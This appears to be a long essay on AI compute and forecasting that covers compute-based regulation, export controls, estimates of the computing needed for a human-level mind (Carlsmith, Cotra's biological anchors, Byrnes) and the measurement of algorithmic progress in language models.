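World output is still growing at about 3% a year, so the four-year doubling hasn't begun. A model has helped improve a famous result about prime numbers, with no visible effect on the economy. If models' abilities stay this far ahead of their economic effects, Christiano's warning period could be shorter than he hoped, even if the technology improves smoothly.

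### Counting chips

The dispute matters for regulation because a government can find out who has a large data centre and set conditions, but it would have very little to inspect if leading AI needed only an insight and some ordinary computers. Hanson wanted to treat AI developers somewhat like the owners of dangerous dogs, who should have to show that they can pay for any harm their animals do. Insurers would then have a reason to test new systems. This works only if a failure leaves someone able to pay and someone to collect, which it would not in Yudkowsky's scenario.

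Lawmakers have mostly used training compute to decide which models to regulate. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, unless they can show that the model doesn't belong in this category. A 2025 California law covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. President Biden's 2023 order on reporting used the same compute threshold, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Astra's training compute is about 94 times the European threshold and 9 times California's.

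A company can estimate training compute before it starts, which makes the measure practical. But a fixed threshold catches less over time. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year, a model that once took $10^{26}$ FLOP will take only $10^{25}$ after

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 3} \approx 2.1 \text{ years}.$$

DeepSeek's reasoning model shows the problem with a compute threshold. Its underlying language model took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, a third of the European threshold, and the reinforcement learning that gave it its new abilities added comparatively little. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but someone has to notice what the model can do first.

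The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The rules have changed repeatedly, and in December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than China could previously buy. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was access to advanced chips, not money. So the controls limited a leading Chinese laboratory, but they didn't stop it from learning within months how to do what OpenAI had shown was possible. Export controls can reduce how many experiments a country runs and how many AIs it can use at once, but they do much less to keep a method secret.

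Yudkowsky came to favour controls on hardware. 1a3orn found this hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's belief in algorithms, since a ban on large clusters would push researchers towards more efficient methods. In a 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky called for shutting down all large clusters and for a ceiling on training compute that would fall as algorithms improved. A falling ceiling answers the objection in principle, but it would eventually fall low enough to restrict computers that millions of people own, as it would need to if he is right about how little hardware a mind needs.

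OpenAI's leaders proposed measuring the model instead of the hardware. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that Altman and Greg Brockman had suggested on November 30 that laboratories agree on a series of limits, and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. The yardstick came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who suggested *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It is the loss $L$ from the scaling laws in another form:

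$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A model with a loss of 2 has a perplexity of about 7.4, which means it is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely ones. Perplexity falls when a laboratory finds a better training method as well as when it buys more chips, so it would reflect some of the ideas that a compute threshold misses.

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and later co-founded Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that laboratories could easily game it. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. That is likely, because rewards for correct answers, which made DeepSeek's model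 much better at mathematics, can improve a model without making it any better at predicting ordinary text.

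## How much computing does a human-level mind need?

Laws based on training compute work only if a dangerous system takes a great deal of compute to train. If somebody could train a human-level mind on a gaming computer, as Steven Byrnes argued in 2025, no workable threshold would cover it. Estimates of the compute needed to train such a mind range from about $10^{22}$ to $10^{41}$ FLOP. They differ partly because people disagree about brains and machines, and partly because people are answering different questions.

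### Running, training and discovering

A finished mind needs a certain number of FLOP/s to run. Training it takes a total number of FLOP, which its developers use once. Discovering a method that works also takes compute, for the experiments researchers run along the way. Turing and Moravec mostly estimated what a finished mind needs, which could be low even if training and discovery need very large amounts of compute.

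Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that needs about $10^{10}$ FLOP to classify a picture. Training it took about $10^{19}$ FLOP, a billion times as much. Neither number includes the networks that researchers built and discarded before arriving at it.

The computing needed to discover a method is the hardest of these amounts to estimate. If researchers have to test $n$ versions at $c$ FLOP each, they need $n \times c$ FLOP. The total can be less than one full training run if small trials are enough to identify the best version, but if researchers have to test every version at full size, a thousand trials take as much computing as a thousand training runs.

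An extreme remark by Yudkowsky, quoted in Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), shows how far apart these quantities can be. Yudkowsky said that a superintelligence could probably run a human-level mind at human speed on a 286, a computer chip from 1982, and that people might eventually manage it on a home computer from 1995. But he didn't know whether getting fairly close to that would take people a hundred years or a thousand, so even he thought the smallest possible program might be extraordinarily hard to find. The claim about the 286 is doubtful, because the chip couldn't keep up with even a few operations on every pixel of a video and can use only 16 megabytes of memory.

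### What the brain suggests about running a mind

Most estimates of the computing needed to run a human-level mind start from the brain, and they depend heavily on how closely the machine has to copy it. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 study of brain emulation estimated that simulating the signals between nerve cells takes about $10^{18}$ FLOP/s. Adding the electrical behaviour inside each cell raises this to $10^{22}$, and adding the cell's chemistry raises it to $10^{25}$. They expected a project with $1 million to be able to afford these machines in 2019, 2033 and 2044 respectively if supercomputer prices kept following their trend, or in 2042, 2068 and 2087 if the price of ordinary computers did. Grace (2015) estimated that the three levels would cost $100,000, $1 billion and $1 trillion an hour at 2015 prices, compared with about $3 an hour for Moravec's estimate.

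Emulating a brain takes a lot of computing power because someone who doesn't know which details of a nerve cell matter has to simulate all of them.

Carlsmith asked instead how much computing would be enough to do the brain's tasks as well as the brain does. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive, and he consulted more than 30 experts. His main method multiplies the number of synapses by the number of signals each one passes per second, and by the FLOP needed to reproduce the effect of a signal:

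$$(10^{14} \text{ to } 10^{15}) \times (0.1 \text{ to } 1) \times (1 \text{ to } 100) = 10^{13} \text{ to } 10^{17} \text{ FLOP/s}$$

Carlsmith used three other methods as checks, including one that scales up from a part of the brain that programs can already imitate, as Moravec did with the retina. He gave this method less weight because the retina differs from the rest of the brain, and because nobody knows exactly what the brain's visual areas compute. Another of the three, which he discussed only briefly, is based on how much information the brain's parts can send each other.

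The remaining method uses energy to set an upper limit. According to Landauer's principle in physics, erasing one bit of information at temperature $T$ takes at least $kT \ln 2$ of energy, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. A brain running on 20 watts at body temperature can therefore erase at most

$$\frac{20}{1.38 \times 10^{-23} \times 310 \times \ln 2} \approx 7 \times 10^{21}$$

bits per second. If each useful operation erases several bits, the brain can't do much more than $10^{21}$ operations a second. Carlsmith thought there was less than a 10% chance that matching it requires more FLOP/s than that.

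Carlsmith concluded that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough for a human-level mind, given the right software. A single Nvidia H100 chip can do that, and a cleverer program might manage with far less. The estimate also assumes that the machine has enough memory and can move data quickly, which is often the limit in practice. Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, warned that the experts he found may have leaned towards low figures.

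### Thirty years of learning

Carlsmith's figure also gives a rough estimate of what it takes to train a person. A brain that does $10^{15}$ FLOP/s for thirty years performs

$$10^{15} \times 30 \times (3.15 \times 10^{7}) \approx 10^{24} \text{ FLOP},$$

where $3.15 \times 10^7$ is the number of seconds in a year. OpenAI used about a third of that to train GPT-3 in 2020. It used about $9.4 \times 10^{26}$ to train GPT-6 Astra, or nearly a thousand human lifetimes. With Carlsmith's full range for the brain, Astra's training comes to somewhere between ten lifetimes and a hundred thousand.

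This makes it hard to argue that a shortage of computing prevents anyone from training a mind the way a brain learns. At the rental price that puts Astra's training at about $1.6 billion, $10^{24}$ FLOP costs about $1.7 million. Thousands of organisations could pay that, but they lack the brain's way of learning.

Astra's training and a childhood produced different things, so the comparison doesn't show that the training was a thousand times less efficient. Astra learned largely from text, while a child spends much of its effort learning to see, move and deal with other people. The estimate of $10^{24}$ FLOP also leaves out the evolution that shaped how the brain learns, so in the terms used above it covers training but not discovery.

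### Cotra's biological anchors

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his work in a 2020 draft report, the most detailed forecast of this kind. She asked how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" model with 2020 methods, and when somebody could afford it. A model counted as transformative if many copies of it, working together, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

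Nobody knew the answer to the first question, so she used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight. Epoch AI summarised them in a 2022 guide to the report:

| Anchor | What it is based on | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain developing from birth to age 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network with a brain's processing power that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | $10^{32}$ | 15% |
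| Genome | A network with a brain's processing power and as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for short horizon, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Long horizon | As for short horizon, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | $10^{37}$ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nerve-cell activity in our ancestors since the first nerve cells | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

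She reserved the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor was much too low.

The lifetime anchor is about 10,000 times the sum in the previous section. Cotra raised it because things people build are often less efficient than their natural counterparts. A lower figure would also have implied a good chance that training runs as large as the one for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, were already enough. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about $10^{21}$ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode, a tiny worm.

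The three horizon anchors carry most of the weight. Each multiplies three numbers:

$$C = F \times H \times n$$

$F$ is the compute the model uses per "subjective second", the time it needs to take in as much as a person does in one second, which for text is three or four words. $H$ is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds before anyone can tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This is clear immediately for a model that predicts the next word, but might take years for one that learns to run a company. $n$ is the number of times the model needs this feedback, which Cotra estimated from scaling laws and the number of parameters. She considered $H$, which could be anything from one subjective second to a billion, the largest uncertainty in the report.

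To estimate when someone could pay for this much computing, Cotra assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years and the price of computing would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country. The result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, which she rounded to 2050. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040.

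### Do machines use compute as brains do?

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary conversation that begins with Moravec in 1988. He argued that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power people have, which is easy to graph; how fast they learn about intelligence and algorithms, which is much harder to measure; and how much computing power AI takes at each level of knowledge, about which "we know almost nothing". Ignorance of any one of these is enough to ruin the forecast. We can't work out the third from the amount of computation in a brain, because a machine may use its computation completely differently.

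Yudkowsky was nevertheless confident that a human-level mind could run on less computing than a brain uses. He pointed out that nerve cells are slow, that exact parts can imitate noisy ones much more easily than the reverse, and that evolution had little time to refine general intelligence. He estimated that the brain uses about half a million times as much energy as physics requires for its computation.

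The energy figure shows that nerve cells are energy-inefficient hardware, since they spend most of that energy pumping ions back across their membranes. It doesn't show that the brain's algorithms waste operations. Yudkowsky is probably right that some program could do what the brain does with less computing, but Cotra wanted to know how much people would need with the methods of 2020, which might be more than a brain uses.

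Cotra had a partial answer to the rest of his criticism. Training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force way to build AI, so the date when it becomes affordable is a soft upper limit on when AI will arrive by any route, and AI will come sooner if people find a better one. In 2015, Grace had defended estimates based on the brain more modestly. She argued that nobody knows how much hardware matters compared with software, but that across the range of possibilities, human-level AI is disproportionately likely to arrive around the same time as human-level hardware.

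Carl Shulman has an explanation for one of the most obvious differences between brains and machines. Raising a child to be a competent twenty-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as a year of the engineer's work. For AI, Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, put the same ratio at several hundred million. Shulman suggests that people simply die too soon to train properly. If the brain's 100 trillion synapses are like parameters, then Hoffmann's rule of 20 tokens per parameter calls for $2 \times 10^{15}$ tokens. At four a second, a person would need

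$$\frac{2 \times 10^{15}}{4 \times 3.15 \times 10^{7}} \approx 16 \text{ million years}$$

to take them in. Early humans would have died of something else long before, so evolution settled for a large brain with very little training.

If Shulman is right, brains and networks are less different than they look, and figures from biology can still be useful once corrected. Byrnes thinks Shulman's point is part of the explanation but doubts that it is most of it. He thinks the brain stores far less than its number of synapses suggests, and that people stop improving at many skills long before the end of their lives. He also sees little reason to expect transformer scaling laws to apply to the brain.

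### What the forecast got wrong

By 2026 Cotra's median looked about twenty years too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published that year on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander went through her assumptions to find out why. He relied on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who had compared both Cotra's forecast and Tom Davidson's later version with Epoch AI's measurements. Davidson's version accounted for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

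Cotra's 2020 forecast was impressively close on the price of computing and on how much companies would spend, but it left out the growing length of training runs. Her big mistake was expecting algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, when it improved by about 200%. Altogether, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had forecast.

An error in a growth rate matters so much because it compounds. GPT-3's training in 2020 fell eleven powers of ten short of the medium-horizon anchor. At a constant growth factor $g$, closing that gap takes $11 / \log_{10} g$ years:

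$$\frac{11}{\log_{10} 3.6} \approx 20 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{11}{\log_{10} 10.7} \approx 11$$

This simple version gives 2040 with Cotra's rate and 2031 with the measured rate. Davidson's full model gave 2030 when Crox put in Epoch AI's numbers.

Cotra had taken her rate mainly from a study of AlexNet, which found that the compute needed to match its performance had halved every 16 months. She then slowed the rate, reasoning that researchers make faster progress on narrow, well-defined tasks than on broad ones. Later work found that progress is faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where people have already found the simple improvements. But using the AlexNet rate unchanged would have closed less than a third of the gap between 30% and 200% on the relevant logarithmic scale. Cotra had acknowledged this weakness, writing that of the four main parts of her model she had "spent the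 least time thinking about algorithmic progress". Another critic, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, had quoted that admission to show that a complicated model can depend on one or two guesses.

Alexander largely clears the anchors themselves. He argues that the highest and lowest cancel out, and that using only the most plausible one, a brain with a horizon of hours to days, hardly changes the result. This is too generous. Cotra's anchors count FLOP at 2020 efficiency, and six years of threefold improvement make Astra's training equivalent to about

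$$9.4 \times 10^{26} \times 3^6 \approx 7 \times 10^{29}$$

of them. That is well above the lifetime anchor, but less than a hundredth of the short-horizon one. At 10.7-fold a year, the largest runs would reach the short-horizon median in about two years and the medium-horizon median in 2031. If transformative AI arrives before then, most of Cotra's weight was on requirements that were too high, and the growth rate was not her only serious error.

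Alexander also rules out a horizon of seconds, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds. But Cotra's horizon is how long a model waits for feedback during training, while the tests Alexander cites, by the research group METR, measure how long a task takes a person. Language models train mostly by predicting the next token, with immediate feedback, and they now often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. This suggests that training with short horizons can produce more capable models than Cotra expected.

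A reader of the blog, David Schneider-Joseph, found a deeper problem, which Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She based this on comparisons such as those between dialysis machines and kidneys, and between solar panels and leaves. Hardly any of these depended on the state of AI in 2020, so the same reasoning would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040. Cotra's model depended on the function Yudkowsky had said was missing, which gives the compute AI takes at a given level of knowledge, and she had no measurement of it.

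Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was partly right. Yudkowsky expected some new idea to make the calculation irrelevant, but progress so far has mostly followed measurable trends. Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, came closest to being an exception, but Alexander thinks the change was too small to count. Yudkowsky also argued that AI would probably come before 2050, because either existing methods would succeed early or people would find better ones. Alexander thinks this was basically right, though the methods that succeeded were the existing ones.

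### Byrnes and the gaming computer

Byrnes (2025) still expects superhuman AI to come from a new idea. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that a fairly simple method of learning, which nobody has discovered yet, would produce it with very little hardware. He doesn't dispute that language models need enormous amounts of compute, but he thinks they are the wrong kind of algorithm.

Byrnes's evidence is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It has about 100 million similar units, and he thinks it is more or less one learning algorithm that starts out random. Its design has to fit in a small genome, and evolution changed little of it between chimpanzees and people. Yet people learned to farm, do science and build rockets, none of which they had evolved to do. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about how the cortex works, but no simulation based on them does anything impressive. Byrnes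 concludes that at least one very powerful learning method remains undiscovered.

In a 2023 essay, Byrnes used Carlsmith's main method to estimate the computing power needed to run a human-level mind. He took the low end for each number and got at most $10^{14}$ FLOP/s. He thought even this was more than necessary, because a programmer who understands an algorithm doesn't have to simulate the parts that run it. For example, a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster directly than by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. An Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming, does about $8 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP/s. Byrnes gave a 75% chance that a gaming computer with this card could run a mind as capable as von Neumann's at human speed, once people had spent a few years improving the program.

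Memory is a weaker point in Byrnes's argument. He first thought an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes, the amount someone would accumulate by permanently learning 100 bits a second for 25 years. He later raised the limit to 100 gigabytes because of people like Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised some 9,000 books. The higher figure is more than the card's own memory holds, but Byrnes kept his conclusion. Jacob Cannell, who has also written about the brain's efficiency, thinks training would take about 1,000 such processors, because of memory rather than arithmetic.

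In the 2025 essay, Byrnes extends the claim to training. He expects a mind of this kind to need less than a thousandth of the $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP that OpenAI used for GPT-4, or less than $2 \times 10^{22}$. Ten H100s at full speed could perform $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP in a little over three weeks. One RTX 4090 would take more than seven years, so his suggestion that a single gaming card might do the training in "many months" requires an even lower figure. Tens of thousands of people and groups could afford to train such a mind, and nobody could monitor them all.

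He also expects very little warning. Language models become useful early because they imitate human writing, but a brain-like system would have to work everything out from experience, as AlphaZero did, so it would look unimpressive until it was nearly finished. He guesses that only 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate the first impressive version from superintelligence, and that this would take two years at most. He thinks the method itself is "probably 5 to 25 years" away. His low figures cover training and running the system, not discovering the method, which has already taken decades of work and billions of dollars. He expects the rest of the search to happen mostly in small experiments with toy models.

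Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, wrote the most detailed reply in the comments. He expects people to find an inefficient version of the method first and make up for its faults with a very large computer. Somebody with a big cluster would then train a system that automates much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also make early versions useful sooner by combining them with language models or training them on human examples. Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a team with fewer than 32 H100s would go from something unimpressive to superintelligence in under two weeks, before anyone better equipped had built powerful AI.

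Go offers some evidence about how quickly a system that learns for itself passes through the human range. Greenblatt estimated that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one took 30 to 300 times as much compute. But 300 times Byrnes's figure of $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP is $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, less than GPT-4 used. The objection holds if the first version already uses all of a large cluster, and Byrnes doesn't think it will.

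Other commenters questioned the idea of a single missing method. One pointed out that evolution improves things step by step, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful before the next one appeared. The commenter suggested there could be twenty separate ideas to find, each giving a somewhat better AI. Another replied that someone who copies a finished steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. A third doubted that the cortex does anything very different from existing networks, since several other designs perform about as well as transformers but not much better. Byrnes answered that his claim was only about the gap between impressive AI and superintelligence, and that any useful half-finished versions would probably do nothing that language models can't already do.

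If the method is supposed to look useless until just before it succeeds, as that answer implies, then years without any sign of it count only slightly against Byrnes's theory. To explain why nobody has found it, he compared it to the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove despite a million-dollar prize. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026. The comparison still holds, since the problem had been open since 1859, but the proof is awkward for Byrnes's view of current AI. He had written that imitating people has a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge, and that no amount of further training would make language models superintelligent.

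Byrnes's expectation that a different method will be needed can be tested, because he predicted that language models will never do things like founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. If one does, the main reason to expect a different method disappears, though a method that needs less computing could still exist. The clearest evidence in his favour would be a system trained from scratch on a few dozen chips, without imitating human text, that learns to do something the largest language models can't. If such a method works first on a huge cluster and reaches small machines only later, Byrnes will have been right about how little computing a mind needs, but Greenblatt will have been right about who builds it first.

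## Do better algorithms depend on more computing power?

Byrnes expects people to find a brain-like learning method mainly through small experiments. That works only if a good idea looks good on a small computer. With language models, some of the most valuable ideas of the past decade gave modest gains in small experiments but probably very large ones in big training runs. Much of what researchers counted as progress in algorithms may therefore also have needed growing compute.

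### Measuring progress in algorithms

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, tracked algorithmic progress in image recognition by how much compute it took to train a network to match AlexNet. Their copy of AlexNet named the right object within five guesses for 79.1% of test pictures. They worked out how much compute later networks needed to reach that accuracy, mostly by running published code. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less than AlexNet, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the training pictures and used half as many operations per pass. Efficiency had doubled about every 16 months, the rate Cotra started from. Moore's law made the same training only 11 times cheaper over the seven years between the two networks.

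Small choices greatly changed the result. When Hernandez and Brown lowered the learning rate smoothly instead of in sudden steps, the measured efficiency of the later networks often rose two- to fourfold. Stopping AlexNet's training after 62 passes instead of 90 would have given almost the same accuracy but reduced the measured gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. The method also leaves out the progress AlexNet itself made, since no earlier program had reached its level. Hernandez and Brown thought it understated progress for that reason.

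Gains from compute and from algorithms multiply. Between 2012 and 2018 the compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and efficiency at AlexNet's level grew 25-fold, so effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which makes it possible to give each factor a share:

$$\frac{\log 25}{\log(300{,}000 \times 25)} \approx \frac{1.4}{6.9} \approx 20\%$$

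By this count, which applies to the largest training runs, algorithms contributed 20% and compute 80%. But most of the growth in compute came from using more chips, not better ones. If we count only the sevenfold improvement that Moore's law would have brought, the share for algorithms rises to 62%, which applies to what a person with a fixed budget could do.

A harder problem is that compute and algorithms usually improve together. Suppose a test score $S$ rises with the logarithm of compute $C$, and also rises with time $t$ as algorithms get better:

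$$S = a \log_{10} C + bt$$

If compute grows by the same factor every year, then $\log_{10} C = gt$ plus a constant, and apart from that constant the score is

$$S = (ag + b)\,t.$$

We can estimate only the sum $ag + b$ from the records. If compute grows tenfold a year and scores rise by ten points a year, compute could account for eight of those points and algorithms for two, or the other way round, and either split would fit the records perfectly. To separate the two, someone has to find or build systems that don't pair newer algorithms with more compute, such as an old program run with a lot of compute.

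### Old programs on new machines

Grace (2013) wrote the first broad survey, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. MIRI's announcement, *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, explains that the institute wanted data on the returns Yudkowsky was asking about. She looked at programs for logic problems, chess and Go, physics simulation, factoring large numbers, industrial planning problems, and some kinds of machine learning. Gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, and fairly smooth from year to year.

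Grace used published work to estimate how much doubling computer speed raises a chess or Go program's rating, and credited the rest of the improvement to software. She suggested treating her figures as optimistic, because people tend to notice and measure problems where they are making fast progress.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider later ran logic programs from 2019 on computers from about 1999, and programs from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. According to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the two combinations solved about the same number of problems, so twenty years of better programs had helped about as much as twenty years of better computers.

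A LessWrong contributor called Hippke ran Stockfish, a leading free chess program, on less and less computing power. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) reports that it could play at Kasparov's level on a 486, an ordinary personal computer from 1994. IBM would not have needed a supercomputer to beat Kasparov if someone had written Stockfish in time. This is the best evidence for Yudkowsky's belief that old desktops could have done far more than anyone got them to do.

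Christiano asked for the reverse test, an old program on a new machine. Hippke first tried Rebel, a champion of the early 1990s, but it lost all 1,000 games, so the result couldn't show how much worse it was. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* therefore compares two versions of Stockfish, from 2013 and 2021. The 2013 version needed 32 times as much compute to play equally well. Over those eight years, a good home computer became about eight times faster, which raised the old version's rating by 189 points. The full gap between the versions is 379 points on one rating list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, so hardware explains 50% or 30% of the improvement, respectively. Hippke tested only fast games.

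The shares of progress credited to hardware and software also depend on the level of play at which people measure them. In a comment on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Christiano used Hippke's results to estimate what it would take to win the 1995 computer chess championship. Modern software would have needed about a fiftieth of the winner's compute, while modern hardware would have cut the cost more than a thousandfold. By that measure, hardware improved much more than software. But software looks far more important at the 2015 level, because faster computers hardly improve the old program beyond a certain point.

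In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued that in the extreme case, the difference between two algorithms can't be expressed as a finite amount of compute. ELIZA-style chatbots, which use hand-written replies, could never match GPT-3 on any computer. Mark Xu, another participant, suggested that each algorithm keeps improving with more compute only over a certain range, and that new algorithms help largely by extending that range. If so, a new algorithm may help little until someone has more compute than the old one could use.

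Shulman argued there that much software work consists of adapting programs to new hardware, since new algorithms often do badly on old machines. Another commenter pointed out that Stockfish is an exception, because it beats older programs on the same computer unless the computer has too little memory to run it. But Hippke found that chess programs based on neural networks lost more strength on slow hardware than conventional ones did. Modern AI also depends on neural networks, which is a reason not to apply the 486 result to it.

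### From threefold to sixtyfold a year

Ho and colleagues collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which better methods have the same effect as adding parameters and data, and that effect grows at a steady rate each year. They estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months, and that better methods were worth a 22,000-fold increase in compute between 2014 and 2023. Actual compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute, which combines the two, grew about 22 billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, actual compute accounts for 58% of that growth.

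Ho and colleagues also estimated how much each factor reduced the models' errors, averaging over the possible orders of adding the factors. They attributed 60% to 95% of the reduction to compute. The range is wide partly because compute and methods had improved together. They also warned that their data did not directly show a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one, because nobody had matched an old model with so little compute.

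Newer estimates use more tests and more recent models but agree less with one another. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on one scale. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the smallest training run so far to reach each capability level. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the length of the tasks that models can complete. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from the falling price of running a model as good as an older one, then removes the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, gives a best guess for all training, including reinforcement learning.

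| Source | Estimated gain in efficiency per year |
|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold (range 2 to 50) |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold (range 2 to 50) |
| MIRI | 60-fold |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows two- to sixfold, while the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold. By those figures, algorithms account for 30% to 53% of the combined growth, measured on a logarithmic scale.

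The higher estimates rest on few models, and a single pair can distort them. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and had used around a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold gain in a month, or

$$5^{12} \approx 244 \text{ million}$$

in a year. The likelier explanation is that the companies had different methods at the same time. The 2024 study assumed that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date, and Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make its growth rate as much as nine times too high. Ho called the objection potentially devastating. "Several times a year" is about as precise as the evidence allows.

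### Taking the improvements out one by one

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss. The components included the function each unit applies to its inputs, the method of representing word order, and the rule that turns slopes into changes to the parameters. Most replacements changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Common ways of changing the learning rate during training made almost no difference.

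The comparison ended with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language before the transformer, which reads a text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate gains suggests that the modern transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM. The measured gain was only 7.9-fold, so the improvements overlap. Gundlach and colleagues took three further gains from published estimates. These were about twofold for mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters on each token, threefold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of dividing text into tokens:

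$$7.9 \times 2 \times 3 \times 1.6 \approx 76$$

That leaves a factor of about 290 missing.

Their explanation is that some gains grow with compute. They trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and subtracted the loss that no model can avoid. The remaining loss $\ell$ fell along a curve for each design:

$$\ell = A\,C^{-\alpha}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad C = \left(\frac{A}{\ell}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

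The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers. With equal exponents, the transformer would save the same fraction of compute at every level. With these, its advantage grows as the target gets harder:

$$\frac{C_{\text{LSTM}}}{C_{\text{transformer}}} \propto \ell^{-(1/0.067 \,-\, 1/0.093)} \approx \ell^{-4.2}$$

At $\ell = 3.4$ the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute. Lowering the target to 2.5 multiplies this advantage by $(3.4/2.5)^{4.2} \approx 3.6$, to about 29, which is what the experiment found.

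The other changes since 2017 that Gundlach and colleagues tested left the exponent nearly the same. Hoffmann's correction to the balance between model size and data matters more in larger runs, where the earlier advice was further off, though it doesn't simply change the exponent. Extending the curves to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, their figure for training a notable model in 2023, they estimate gains of 352-fold from moving to transformers, 3.7-fold from Hoffmann's correction and 2.6-fold from everything else. The total is about 3,360-fold, within a factor of seven of the 22,000. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from the two changes whose value grows with compute.

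The largest LSTM runs used about $10^{17}$ FLOP, so this extrapolation extends the curves roughly 100,000-fold beyond the data. If the difference between the exponents is 25% larger or smaller, and the curves still match the experiments at $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total could range from 485 to 35,860. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the evidence that past progress favoured large scales as conclusive, which is too strong. Researchers could test much of the extrapolation directly. At the chip rental price that puts Astra's training at $1.6 billion, a run of $10^{20}$ FLOP costs about $170 and one of $10^{22}$ about $17,000, though LSTMs use such chips less efficiently.

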